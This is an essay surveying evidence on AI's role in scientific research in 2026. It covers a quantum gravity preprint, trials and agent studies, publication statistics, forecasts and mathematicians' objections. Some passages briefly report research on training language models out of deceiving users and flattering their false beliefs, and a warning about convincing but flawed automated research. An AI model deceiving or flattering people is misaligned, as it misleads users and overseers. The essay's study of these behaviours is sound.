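Some theories cannot practically be tested by experiment. General relativity describes gravity as the curvature of space and time, while quantum mechanics describes matter and the other forces. When physicists combine the two in the usual way, by treating gravity as small ripples on a fixed background, their calculations eventually produce infinities that they cannot remove. String theory and loop quantum gravity are the best-known attempts to solve this problem, and no experiment has confirmed either.

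On 25 November 2026, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted a preprint, *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*. It presents a proposal for quantizing gravity that he developed over several months with GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens. The preprint lists his affiliation as Stanford University, but he also works for OpenAI, which supplied the computing power.

Chandrasekaran starts with a causal diamond, the region of spacetime between two events. If a flash of light goes off at the earlier event, the diamond contains everything that the flash could influence and that could still influence the later event. The construction then has four main stages:

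1. Solve part of Einstein's equations on the light cones that form the diamond's boundary. This leaves a smaller set of quantities that can vary freely.
2. Turn these quantities into quantum ones. In ordinary quantum mechanics, position x and momentum p satisfy xp − px = iħ, where ħ is a very small constant. Chandrasekaran imposes rules of the same kind on the gravitational quantities.
3. Build a space of quantum states on which the rules hold.
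4. Join neighbouring diamonds by summing over the possible states on the boundary they share. This gives amplitudes for larger regions.

He reports a finite answer for the creation and annihilation of a pair of gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, where the usual method gives infinity. A simple integral shows how that can happen:

∫ dx / (x(1 + Gx)), from x = 1 to infinity, = ln(1 + 1/G).

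For any positive G the answer is finite (about 4.6 when G = 0.01). But if you first expand the expression in powers of G, as physicists usually do with the strength of gravity, the leading term is the integral of 1/x, which is infinite. Chandrasekaran claims that something similar happens with gravitons, so the infinity comes from the approximation and not from gravity.

He also derives the Bekenstein–Hawking formula, in which a black hole's entropy equals a quarter of its surface area in suitable units, along with a known correction to it. In the low-energy limit, he recovers Einstein's equations with the first quantum corrections. A correct theory would have to pass these tests, but physicists knew the answers in advance, and other approaches reproduce the entropy formula too. Because wrong theories can also pass such tests, success is only weak evidence when few proposals are right.

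Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), which appeared five days before the preprint, illustrates the same point with general relativity. Einstein's theory explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. Physicists were much more impressed by its prediction of how far the Sun would bend starlight, which astronomers checked during the 1919 eclipse. Chandrasekaran's preprint offers nothing measurable at present. Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* also notes that the preprint covers only space without matter, and that a footnote describes one step as heuristic, meaning plausible but unproved.

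The sharpest technical objection concerns general relativity's basic symmetry, that the laws of physics do not depend on the choice of coordinates. *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, summarises a critic's argument that the preprint takes this symmetry as an axiom without proving that a consistent quantum theory with that property exists. Chandrasekaran says in an appendix that his version of gravity satisfies the necessary axioms. He relies on the symmetry to show that a causal diamond of limited size has only finitely many independent quantum states, so he loses that argument if the symmetry fails in the quantum theory. The critic adds that solving part of the equations before making the theory quantum may not lead to a unique result.

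Several physicists dismissed the preprint. Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* reports that Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London thought it did not come close to a quantum theory of gravity and solved none of the serious problems. Oppenheim supports a rival theory, which is a reason to check his objections but not to ignore them. Peter Woit called the preprint worthless and a publicity stunt by OpenAI, saying he had looked at thousands of similar claims and none had held up. That record justifies a low initial estimate of the preprint's chance of being right, but it does not identify a mistake in it.

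Formal proof can check the mathematics of a physical theory, but not whether the theory describes nature. In October 2026, the particle physicist Nathaniel Craig, then on a one-year visit to OpenAI, posted a preprint about putting the weak nuclear force on a lattice, a grid of points that stands in for continuous space and time. Astra wrote much of the proof, and the tests included checks in Lean. In *AI and Chiral Fermions*, Woit says he found this work more interesting, partly because Craig had chosen an important problem outside his own expertise. Craig's result is mainly a mathematical statement about a theory that experiments already support. Lean could check a precise theorem from Chandrasekaran's preprint in the same way, but it could not show whether gravity in the real universe follows his construction.

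In an October talk about another project, Chandrasekaran said that the scientist should choose the question, set the physical assumptions and judge which results matter, according to Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026). AI agents then do calculations, explore alternatives and look for mistakes.

The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri pointed out that the preprint contains an enormous amount of work, which would have taken years before AI. Experts still need a long time to read it critically. Oppenheim used Claude to help review it, and Claude listed more than ten problems. A physicist has to check each of those too, because a model can err as easily when reviewing work as when producing it.

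## Trials, large-scale studies and models of research speed

Nobody can tell whether Gemini and Maria saved chemists years or only weeks by finding the reaction in 31 days, because nobody ran the same project without AI. In a randomised trial, researchers make that comparison by assigning people by chance to work with or without AI. The two groups differ at the start only by luck, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the AI.

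### A trial with laboratory novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind with laboratory novices. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on a series of biology tasks. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The core sequence was growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The staff who tested the samples did not know which group had made them.

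Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates is wide (0.24 to 2.62), so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Because so few people finished, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

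The partial results are more informative. AI users succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. A larger share of the AI group reached each of 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons they had planned.

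The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and chemicals, and novices were unlikely to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. Between weeks two and eight, AI users came to think that AI had helped them less, while the other group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

The trial used models from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. The trial is therefore a poor guide to how much models from late 2026 would help a novice. It also did not test trained scientists, who are much better able to recognise a bad suggestion.

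### Agents that do the research themselves

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could do a research project by themselves. They used the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not find the answers online. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and extra computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

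They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly every technical fault without help. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction about this beforehand had expected them to get stuck. The agents' main weakness was judgement. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours because of small tests, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

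Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions. Anonymous review would remove that bias but add a lot of noise. NeurIPS has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees, and the results implied that a second committee would reject about half of the papers the first accepted. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software and got similar results, so the failures were not specific to one model.

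Agents did much better in a study where a program could score their work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had teams of five agents look for ways to train small language models out of bad behaviour, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their false beliefs. An agent could propose a method, train the model for about 30 minutes, see the score and try again. The study also collected 30 ideas, covering seven kinds of bad behaviour, from 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety research. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. At $4 an hour for each agent, model use for a team cost about $130 over that time, not counting the computing for the experiments. A person who took the full eight hours to develop an idea cost $1,200.

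The comparison favours the agents because the people could not test and revise their ideas, and Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct contest. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If the scores of 150 equally good methods differed only by random noise, the best would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The best of four human ideas, roughly the number for each kind of behaviour, would be only about 1 standard deviation above. The agents' methods did improve the models, since they also worked on a test the agents had never seen, but their lead over the human ideas may be smaller than it looks.

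Chen and colleagues tested whether agents do better when an experienced researcher chooses their direction. They compared 30 runs that started from human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the results were about the same. Human guidance at the start may add little when a program can score every attempt.

*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compares research proposals by people who worked with an AI partner and people who worked with a human partner. Human reviewers scored the AI-assisted proposals 0.04 points higher on average (95% confidence interval −0.31 to 0.40), so the study found no clear difference. In 19 of 20 cases, the two proposals addressed different questions, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the partner from the effect of the topic.

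### AI use across millions of papers

Publication records cover most of science over decades, far more than trials that follow a few people for a few weeks. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to identify papers that had used AI from their titles and abstracts, and found about 311,000. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier.

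Scientists who use AI may differ in other ways from those who don't, so these figures do not show that AI tripled anyone's output. Suppose that AI has no effect on output, and that one scientist in five works in a rich laboratory and publishes six papers a year, while the others publish one. If half of the scientists in rich laboratories use AI but only 5% of the others do, AI users will average 4.6 papers and non-users 1.6, a ratio of 2.9, which is close to the one Hao and colleagues found.

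Hao and colleagues partly address this by comparing scientists with similar early careers. AI users still have an advantage, and they conclude that AI itself contributes to it. This is reasonable evidence that AI users weren't simply better from the start. But scientists with similar early careers can still differ later in funding, access to data or the popularity of their field.

Hao and colleagues were puzzled that disruptive discoveries were becoming rarer across science while AI was producing famous breakthroughs, according to Zou (2026) in *Study says AI narrows research focus*. To measure how broad research is, they represented each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and measured the width of the region that a sample of papers covered. The regions covered by samples of AI papers were 4.63% narrower than those covered by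 samples of other papers. The availability of data seems to be a major reason, as the team found that AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data but was almost unrelated to an area's popularity or funding.

This compares two groups of papers, so it doesn't show how science changed after AI. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, and they could cluster around rich datasets while other researchers kept studying other things. Science as a whole would become narrower only if AI drew people away from neglected subjects. That is plausible given the career advantages, but harder to show.

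*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports a more favourable result: AI use is associated with greater novelty and more citations, though the link depends on how researchers use it. Both results could be right, since a paper might combine ideas in an unusual way and still belong to a crowded field. This study is also observational, so it has the same difficulty showing that AI use caused the differences.

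Most of the AI in Hao and colleagues' data is older machine learning, such as programs that classify images, so the results may not apply to language models. Future studies of language models will have trouble finding scientists who do not use them. *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象* (王, 2026) reports an estimate that language models helped write 77% of biomedical papers published in 2025, up from 52% in 2024, and nearly 90% of those published in December 2025. The method cannot distinguish a paper that AI wrote from one whose grammar it corrected. Even so, the few scientists who avoid AI completely may soon be too unusual to serve as a comparison group.

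### More papers to check

Writing papers faster doesn't speed up science if somebody still has to read them. *More Versus Better, Part III* reports that submissions to *Organization Science*, a leading management journal, have risen 42% since the release of ChatGPT, mainly because of AI-generated text. If reviewers spent the same total time as before, each paper would get about 30% less of it. Cohen's *AI is flooding peer review* reports that the journal's editors analysed 6,957 submissions and found that those with more AI text tended to be harder to read.

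Editors also reject papers with a lot of AI text more often. Carrigan's *Using LLMs to help you write papers doesn't help you get them published* quotes the journal's finding that the share rejected without review was nearly 30 percentage points higher for manuscripts with more than 30% AI text. Editors invited revisions for only 3.2% of manuscripts with at least 70% AI text, less than a third of the rate for those with little AI text. AI may have made those papers worse, but authors with weak results may also rely on it more.

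AI could reduce the burden by reviewing papers too. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews with those of well-paid human experts and found the AI reviews better on every measure they could construct. Earlier comparisons conflict. In one, human reviewers raised more varied points than ChatGPT about 119 articles in a medical journal. In another, two editors at a different journal preferred AI reviews on five of seven criteria.

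*How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) compares AI assessments of finance papers with whether the papers were later published in the field's top three journals. It concludes that an AI referee can tell whether a paper is right and clearly written, but not whether it is important. If this holds in other fields, AI could do much of the checking while people decide which papers deserve attention.

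### How slow steps limit the total gain

A simple formula explains why a huge improvement in one part of research can have a modest effect on the whole. Suppose AI speeds up a share f of a project's time by a factor of s and leaves the rest unchanged. Then

total gain = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. For example, take a ten-month project with six months of reading, analysis and writing and four months of experiments. If AI does the first part 100 times faster, the six months shrink to about two days, but the experiments still take four months. With f = 0.6 and s = 100, the gain is

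1 / (0.4 + 0.006) ≈ 2.5.

Making the AI a million times faster would hardly help, because the gain cannot exceed 1/0.4, or 2.5. Requarth's *AI won't fix a broken system* quotes an analysis that compares this approach to "adding lanes to a highway when the slowdown is actually caused by a tollbooth".

The formula assumes that scientists do the same project in the same way, only faster, and it does not measure the quality of the result. If AI also raised the share of projects that succeed from 10% to 20%, the number of discoveries per year would rise about fivefold instead of 2.5-fold. But the gain could be smaller if scientists had to spend months correcting AI's mistakes.

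### Amodei's forecast

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, considered these limits in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Economists ask how much an extra worker adds when the amount of land and machinery stays the same. Amodei similarly asks about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much more research a smarter or larger workforce could do when it is still limited by the time cells take to grow, missing data and the rules for clinical trials. He thinks a superhuman AI could add much despite such limits, but could not transform everything at once.

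Amodei forecasts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, counted from the arrival of what he calls powerful AI. *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats his definition, which requires a system to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. This tenfold gain is much larger than the 2.5-fold gain in the example above. It is possible only if the steps that AI cannot shorten take up less than a tenth of the time that research takes now.

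One of Amodei's arguments is that a few researchers make a large share of the major discoveries, often several each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. In *From Machines of Loving Grace*, Lockwood finds this argument very compelling. The pattern does show that better researchers make more discoveries under the same physical limits, although successful scientists also get more money and better students. Amodei is very sceptical that AI could produce 100 years of progress in a single year. He has a commercial interest in optimism about AI, but his forecast specifies an amount of progress and a period, so people can eventually check it.

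### Ideas that become harder to find

Another obstacle is that each discovery may need more work than the last. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues calculated research productivity by dividing the growth rate of some outcome by the number of researchers working on it. They found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, and that research productivity across the American economy halved about every 13 years. The country therefore had to double its research effort in that time to keep growing at the same rate.

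In *The Burden of Knowledge* (2009), Benjamin Jones suggested one reason why ideas may be getting harder to find. As knowledge accumulates, newcomers have to study longer before they reach the frontier, and they compensate by specialising more and working in larger teams. A language model could ease this burden, since it has been trained on text from every specialty and its copies don't need to repeat the training. But AI would not help in the same way if ideas are harder to find because scientists have already made the easy discoveries.

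A rough calculation shows how much this matters for Amodei's forecast. Suppose research gets harder with each discovery, at the rate Bloom and colleagues found for the whole economy. AI then multiplies total research effort by M overnight, and effort continues to grow at its usual rate. After t years, the amount of progress, measured in years at the old pace, is

13 × log₂(1 + M × (2^(t/13) − 1)).

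If M is 10, ten years produce about 39 years of progress instead of 100, because the extra discoveries use up the easier ideas sooner. Getting 50 years of progress in ten would take about 19 times the effort, and getting 100 years would take about 290 times. Harder ideas therefore don't rule out the forecast, since companies can run very many copies of a model. The calculation assumes that AI effort is as useful as human effort, that copies don't duplicate one another's work, and that laboratories can keep up, so the effort needed could be much higher. Biology may also differ from the economy as a whole.

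### Making the slow steps shorter

Optimists reply that AI could speed up the slow steps too. If the four months of experiments in the ten-month project shrank to one, the overall speedup would be 1 / (0.1 + 0.006), or about 9.4, close to Amodei's tenfold.

A simulation can replace an experiment. AlphaFold is the best evidence for this, although it depended on the many protein shapes that scientists had already measured. No existing simulation of the human body could replace a clinical trial.

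Laboratories can save time by running experiments in parallel. If each recipe takes a robot a week, one robot will need almost two years to try 100 recipes, while 100 robots will finish in a week. But ten week-long experiments take ten weeks if each must wait for the previous result, however many robots there are. If each experiment has two possible outcomes, the laboratory could instead run, at the same time, all 1,023 experiments that might be needed, then use the ten that matter. That would cost about 100 times as much, and it is impossible when a later experiment needs material that an earlier one produces.

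AI could also help scientists choose better experiments. If one idea in 20 works and each test takes a month, a scientist will need 20 months on average to find one that works. A model that raised the success rate to one in five would cut that to five months. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to forecast whether an idea will work, so that researchers can save their longest experiments for the most promising ideas. Zitnik and colleagues propose that AI systems review hypotheses as results come in and record which hypothesis led to each result, while scientists decide which experiments to run.

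The trial by Hong and colleagues provides some direct evidence that AI can shorten physical work. AI users needed fewer attempts to grow the cells and finished about six days sooner, although the cells themselves grew no faster. The Chan–Lam project's 10,080 reactions show that a robotic laboratory can test ideas on a large scale. Neither shows a tenfold gain over a whole project, from the first question to a confirmed result.

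### Why average effects are small and the best results are large

The age of the models partly explains why controlled studies found small effects while AI systems have solved famous mathematical problems. The novices in Hong and colleagues' study used models more than a year older than those behind the proofs and the chemical reaction of autumn 2026, and success rates on open mathematical problems rose quickly even between models released a few months apart.

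Both Kirgis and colleagues' agents and Chen and colleagues' agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so the date cannot explain why the former failed and the latter succeeded. Their tasks were very different. Chen and colleagues' agents got a score for every method they tested, so they could easily discard bad ideas and build on good ones. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer to the question. They got reviews, but they could not tell from a review whether the next experiment would be any better. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of a worse outcome on tasks like theirs, in which the research looks convincing but contains errors that neither people nor agents notice.

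An expert can get much more than a novice out of a model that is often wrong, because the expert is better able to catch its errors. The physicists who worked with OpenAI's models on gluons could spend a week checking the answer by hand. A novice who received the wrong DNA sequence might find out only after a failed experiment, if at all.

Averages can also hide rare but very large benefits. Suppose AI makes no difference to 999 projects out of 1,000 but makes the remaining one 1,000 times as valuable. The average value of a project would roughly double, yet a trial with 77 AI-assisted projects would have a 93% chance of including no such project and finding no effect. A list of famous AI discoveries would have the opposite fault of including only the rare successes. To distinguish this pattern from a small benefit spread over every project, researchers would need a much larger random sample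 of projects, with and without AI, and would have to follow them long enough to learn which results mattered.

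## What experts forecast and how mathematicians judge the results

Without evidence of that kind, people who want to know whether machines will outperform humans at every task often turn to expert forecasts.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, the research group behind Grace and colleagues' survey, has asked AI researchers several times when they expect high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023, and by 2042 in the survey published in September 2026. The 2023 forecast also gave a 10% chance by 2027, so the 50% date alone doesn't show how uncertain the timing is.

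Forecasters should change their minds when they get new evidence, but they should not be able to predict the direction of the change. If AI researchers could tell that the next survey would give an earlier date, they should already have given an earlier date in this one. The date moved earlier in both of the last two surveys, which is a weak reason to suspect that 2042 is still too late, because two revisions are very few and different people answered each time.

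The surveys give much later dates for full automation of labour, when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The forecasts gave this a 50% chance by 2138 in the 2016 survey, by 2164 in the 2022 survey and by 2116 in the 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues suggest some explanations for this gap, and two differences between the questions may also help explain it. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. And people asked about occupations had to forecast the automation of several particular jobs beforehand, which may have made them think of more obstacles. If wording can move the answer by about seventy years, the difference between 2047 and 2042 means very little.

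### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and a panel of experts a similar question in April and May 2026. Its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), defines AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree that AGI exists before 2100. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

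The 2050 date is easy to misread as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. Since it assumes that AGI arrives this century, the overall chance is closer to

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40%.

This is only approximate, because the medians of separate questions cannot strictly be multiplied. The institute's forecast is later than AI Impacts', even though its definition is easier to meet in that it leaves out physical jobs and does not require machines to be cheaper. The choice of experts may matter as much as the definition. The panel answered before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, and the institute wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

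### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts of AI progress in mathematics have mostly been too slow. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. Two systems did so in July 2025. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers expected machines to need 22 years to prove theorems worthy of top journals, and 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI's agents solved such a problem after three years.

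Terence Tao's forecast was more accurate. In 2024 he compared working with a chatbot to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student", according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026). But before AI had solved any Millennium problem, he told Live Science (*AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*) that within a few years AI systems would sweep through the literature and solve thousands of conjectures, a few of them high-profile. OpenAI's October release was a smaller example of this.

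Forecasts of when AI will be able to do whole jobs have more often been too early. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better within five years. Hospitals still need radiologists, who advise other doctors and perform procedures as well as reading scans.

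The missed forecasts in mathematics are a poor reason to move every forecast earlier, because proof checkers can score millions of attempts in mathematics, while most jobs include tasks that nobody can score quickly.

### The case for early and broad superiority

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be only one or two years away, though it could also take much longer. He argued that AI has improved steadily for years as developers used more computing power, and that AI now writes much of Anthropic's code, which speeds up work on the next model. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Kirgis and colleagues' results are evidence against the fastest version of this process, since their agents handled the engineering well but had poor research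 judgement.

Hinton said in 2023, without much confidence, that AI smarter than people might be 5 to 20 years away. In 2025 he predicted that AI would become much better than people at mathematics within about ten years. His reason was that mathematics, like chess, is a closed system with rules, so a machine can set itself problems and check its own answers. This is a good reason to expect rapid progress in mathematics, but it doesn't apply to nursing or diplomacy.

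Some mathematicians make stronger predictions about their own field than Hinton does. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in July 2026 and announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He told Understanding AI, in *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, that AI would "very shortly" be "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do". The magazine's reporter interviewed more than 20 mathematicians at the same conference, and many expected AI to complement their work, at least in the near future. Those interviews took place before OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof.

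On 16 September, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, signed a letter calling AI development an emergency. They wrote that AI models now match the best human mathematicians in many areas of mathematics, and that similar strength in other technical fields, such as cybersecurity, was "highly likely", according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’*. As experts, they are well placed to judge the mathematics. Their inference about other fields is weaker, because mathematical results can be checked almost perfectly, and success in mathematics is a poor guide to fields that lack such checks.

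### The case for slower or narrower progress

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He thinks text contains too little information about the physical world, and that a machine needs an internal model to predict the results of its actions. But he has long said that machines will eventually surpass people in every domain, and he founded a company to build machines with such models.

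In September, the psychologist Gary Marcus disputed the claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026). He has argued for years that language models are unreliable on problems unlike those in their training data. The gaps between AI systems' results on different tests support his view of current systems, but they are little evidence of what systems will be like in ten years.

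Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a different kind of reason in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy over decades, because organisations take a long time to adopt even very good technology. They also doubt that people are so limited at many real-world tasks that AI could far outperform them. As a test, they predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues' result on persuasion is evidence against the second prediction, although giving money to charity is not clearly against a donor's interests. Kapoor's 2026 experiment with Kirgis and colleagues fits Narayanan and Kapoor's general view better.

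Most of these people have something to gain from their forecasts. Amodei sells language models, LeCun is building a rival to them, and Marcus has built much of his public reputation on criticising them. It is therefore better to weigh their arguments than to count the names on each side. The forecasts also conflict less than they seem to, because Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim is about adoption and Amodei's is about ability. Together, the surveys and the named experts give good reason to take seriously the possibility that machines will outperform humans at most intellectual tasks within a few decades. They are too unreliable to give a date, and they cannot show that machines will outperform humans at every task.

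### The Fields medallists' statement

Mathematicians can judge existing results more reliably than they can forecast future ones. On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, a group of Fields medallists published a joint statement. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) includes the full text with 25 names. Truthout's *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations* (2026) gives the number of medallists as 27, perhaps because two more signed after publication. Nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the statement by 22 September.

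The medallists accept that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields, but they object to companies using these problems as benchmarks. They see solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for the main goal of understanding, and say that mass-producing true-or-false answers could "destroy fertile ground". They also say that companies rush to announce solutions without explaining the new ideas or citing the earlier work behind them. They think AI could improve mathematics, depending on what the people who control it decide.

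Mathematicians whose reputations rest on solving hard problems have a reason to play down AI that solves them. Their agreement that AI can solve these problems is therefore stronger evidence than a company's announcement. Their warning about harm deserves more caution, because it is a forecast and their profession's status is at stake.

Tao has changed his mind about AI companies. Howlett (2026) notes in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that Tao appeared in an OpenAI promotional video only months before signing. In an October lecture, Tao said that further "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" was actively harming mathematics, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. Bumiller reports in *Why one of the world’s greatest mathematicians is on a ‘war footing’* that Tao is particularly worried about young mathematicians,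 who may lose years of work when a company releases hundreds of results at once. Supervisors usually give students problems that are new but not too hard, and AI systems can now solve many of those.

James Maynard, another signatory, told NPR that the Navier–Stokes episode could have shown how well people and AI work together, but that people's decisions had turned it into a "scrappy, messy battle". The Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reported in *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026) that Hugo Duminil-Copin cried when OpenAI's October papers solved many of the problems he was working on. He recovered quickly, and compared himself to someone who weeps over a destroyed house and then builds another just as beautiful. He now sees a chance for mathematicians to spend more time sharing their knowledge with other scientists, teachers and the public.

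### What the companies changed

On 21 September, OpenAI announced an advisory group of nine mathematicians and physicists, including Martin Hairer, Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. According to the group, which calls itself AGMAI, OpenAI first approached some of the members about an external board, and they decided to set up an independent group instead. The members are unpaid, can criticise OpenAI publicly and will publish their recommendations. But they have no power over any company's decisions, and *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group* (Rai, 2026) reports that they will not advise OpenAI on the pace of its mathematical research. The medallists' main complaint was about the race itself, so the group deals with only part of that complaint.

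In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) admits that companies can ignore the group or use it for publicity. He joined because he had signed a statement calling for urgent action and thought it would be hypocritical to refuse the first chance to talk. He also thought that mathematicians who would not explain how to publish results properly could hardly complain about companies' "abject levels of scholarship".

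More than 300 people attended a meeting at the Royal Society on 29 October, and another 700 joined online. By then OpenAI had released its 722 manuscripts but was keeping its Yang–Mills proof secret. Hindustan Times reports that mathematicians at the meeting did not think AI companies were keeping their promises to be more open. Infobae's *Matemáticos temen que OpenAI y Anthropic controlen quién accede a los hallazgos* (2026) reports that Martin Bridson of the Clay Mathematics Institute feared companies would hoard knowledge behind paywalls. He asked why companies should decide who can use the best models, when scientific committees advise on who can use the particle collider at CERN.

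OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised $5 million to a Simons Foundation fund that gives some researchers access to their models. The combined $10 million is less than NPR estimates OpenAI spent in September on its attempt at the Millennium problems. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London said no institution in Romania, where she was born, could apply. Hairer thinks freely available models are no substitute because they are not as good. Tao said Anthropic also pays mathematicians to write up its models' solutions, which helps with the poor explanations but lets the company choose who writes the papers. The meeting ended without a joint statement or a date for further talks with the companies.

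### Whether a proof nobody understands is progress

The medallists' complaint rests on a view that the mathematician William Thurston set out in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. He thought mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding of mathematics, rather than only how they prove theorems. As a young man he had proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Other mathematicians soon began to leave the field. Thurston concluded that his papers had presented results without the way of thinking behind them. In later work he spent much more time explaining his ideas, and the field around those ideas grew.

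Applied to AI, the argument goes like this:

1. The aim of mathematics is human understanding.
2. A proof serves that aim only when people understand it.
3. So a proof that nobody understands is not yet progress.

Gowers, who won a Fields Medal in 1998, refused to sign the medallists' statement because he disagrees with the first step. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, describes a spectrum. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, and others try to understand in order to solve problems. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having both. (OpenAI gives him free access to its models but has never paid him.)

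The second step is also too strong. The Riemann proof has already made many other theorems unconditional, although nobody fully understands it. A mathematician who knows that a statement is true can also stop looking for counterexamples. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind adds, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), that mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they do not fully understand. His example is the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb.

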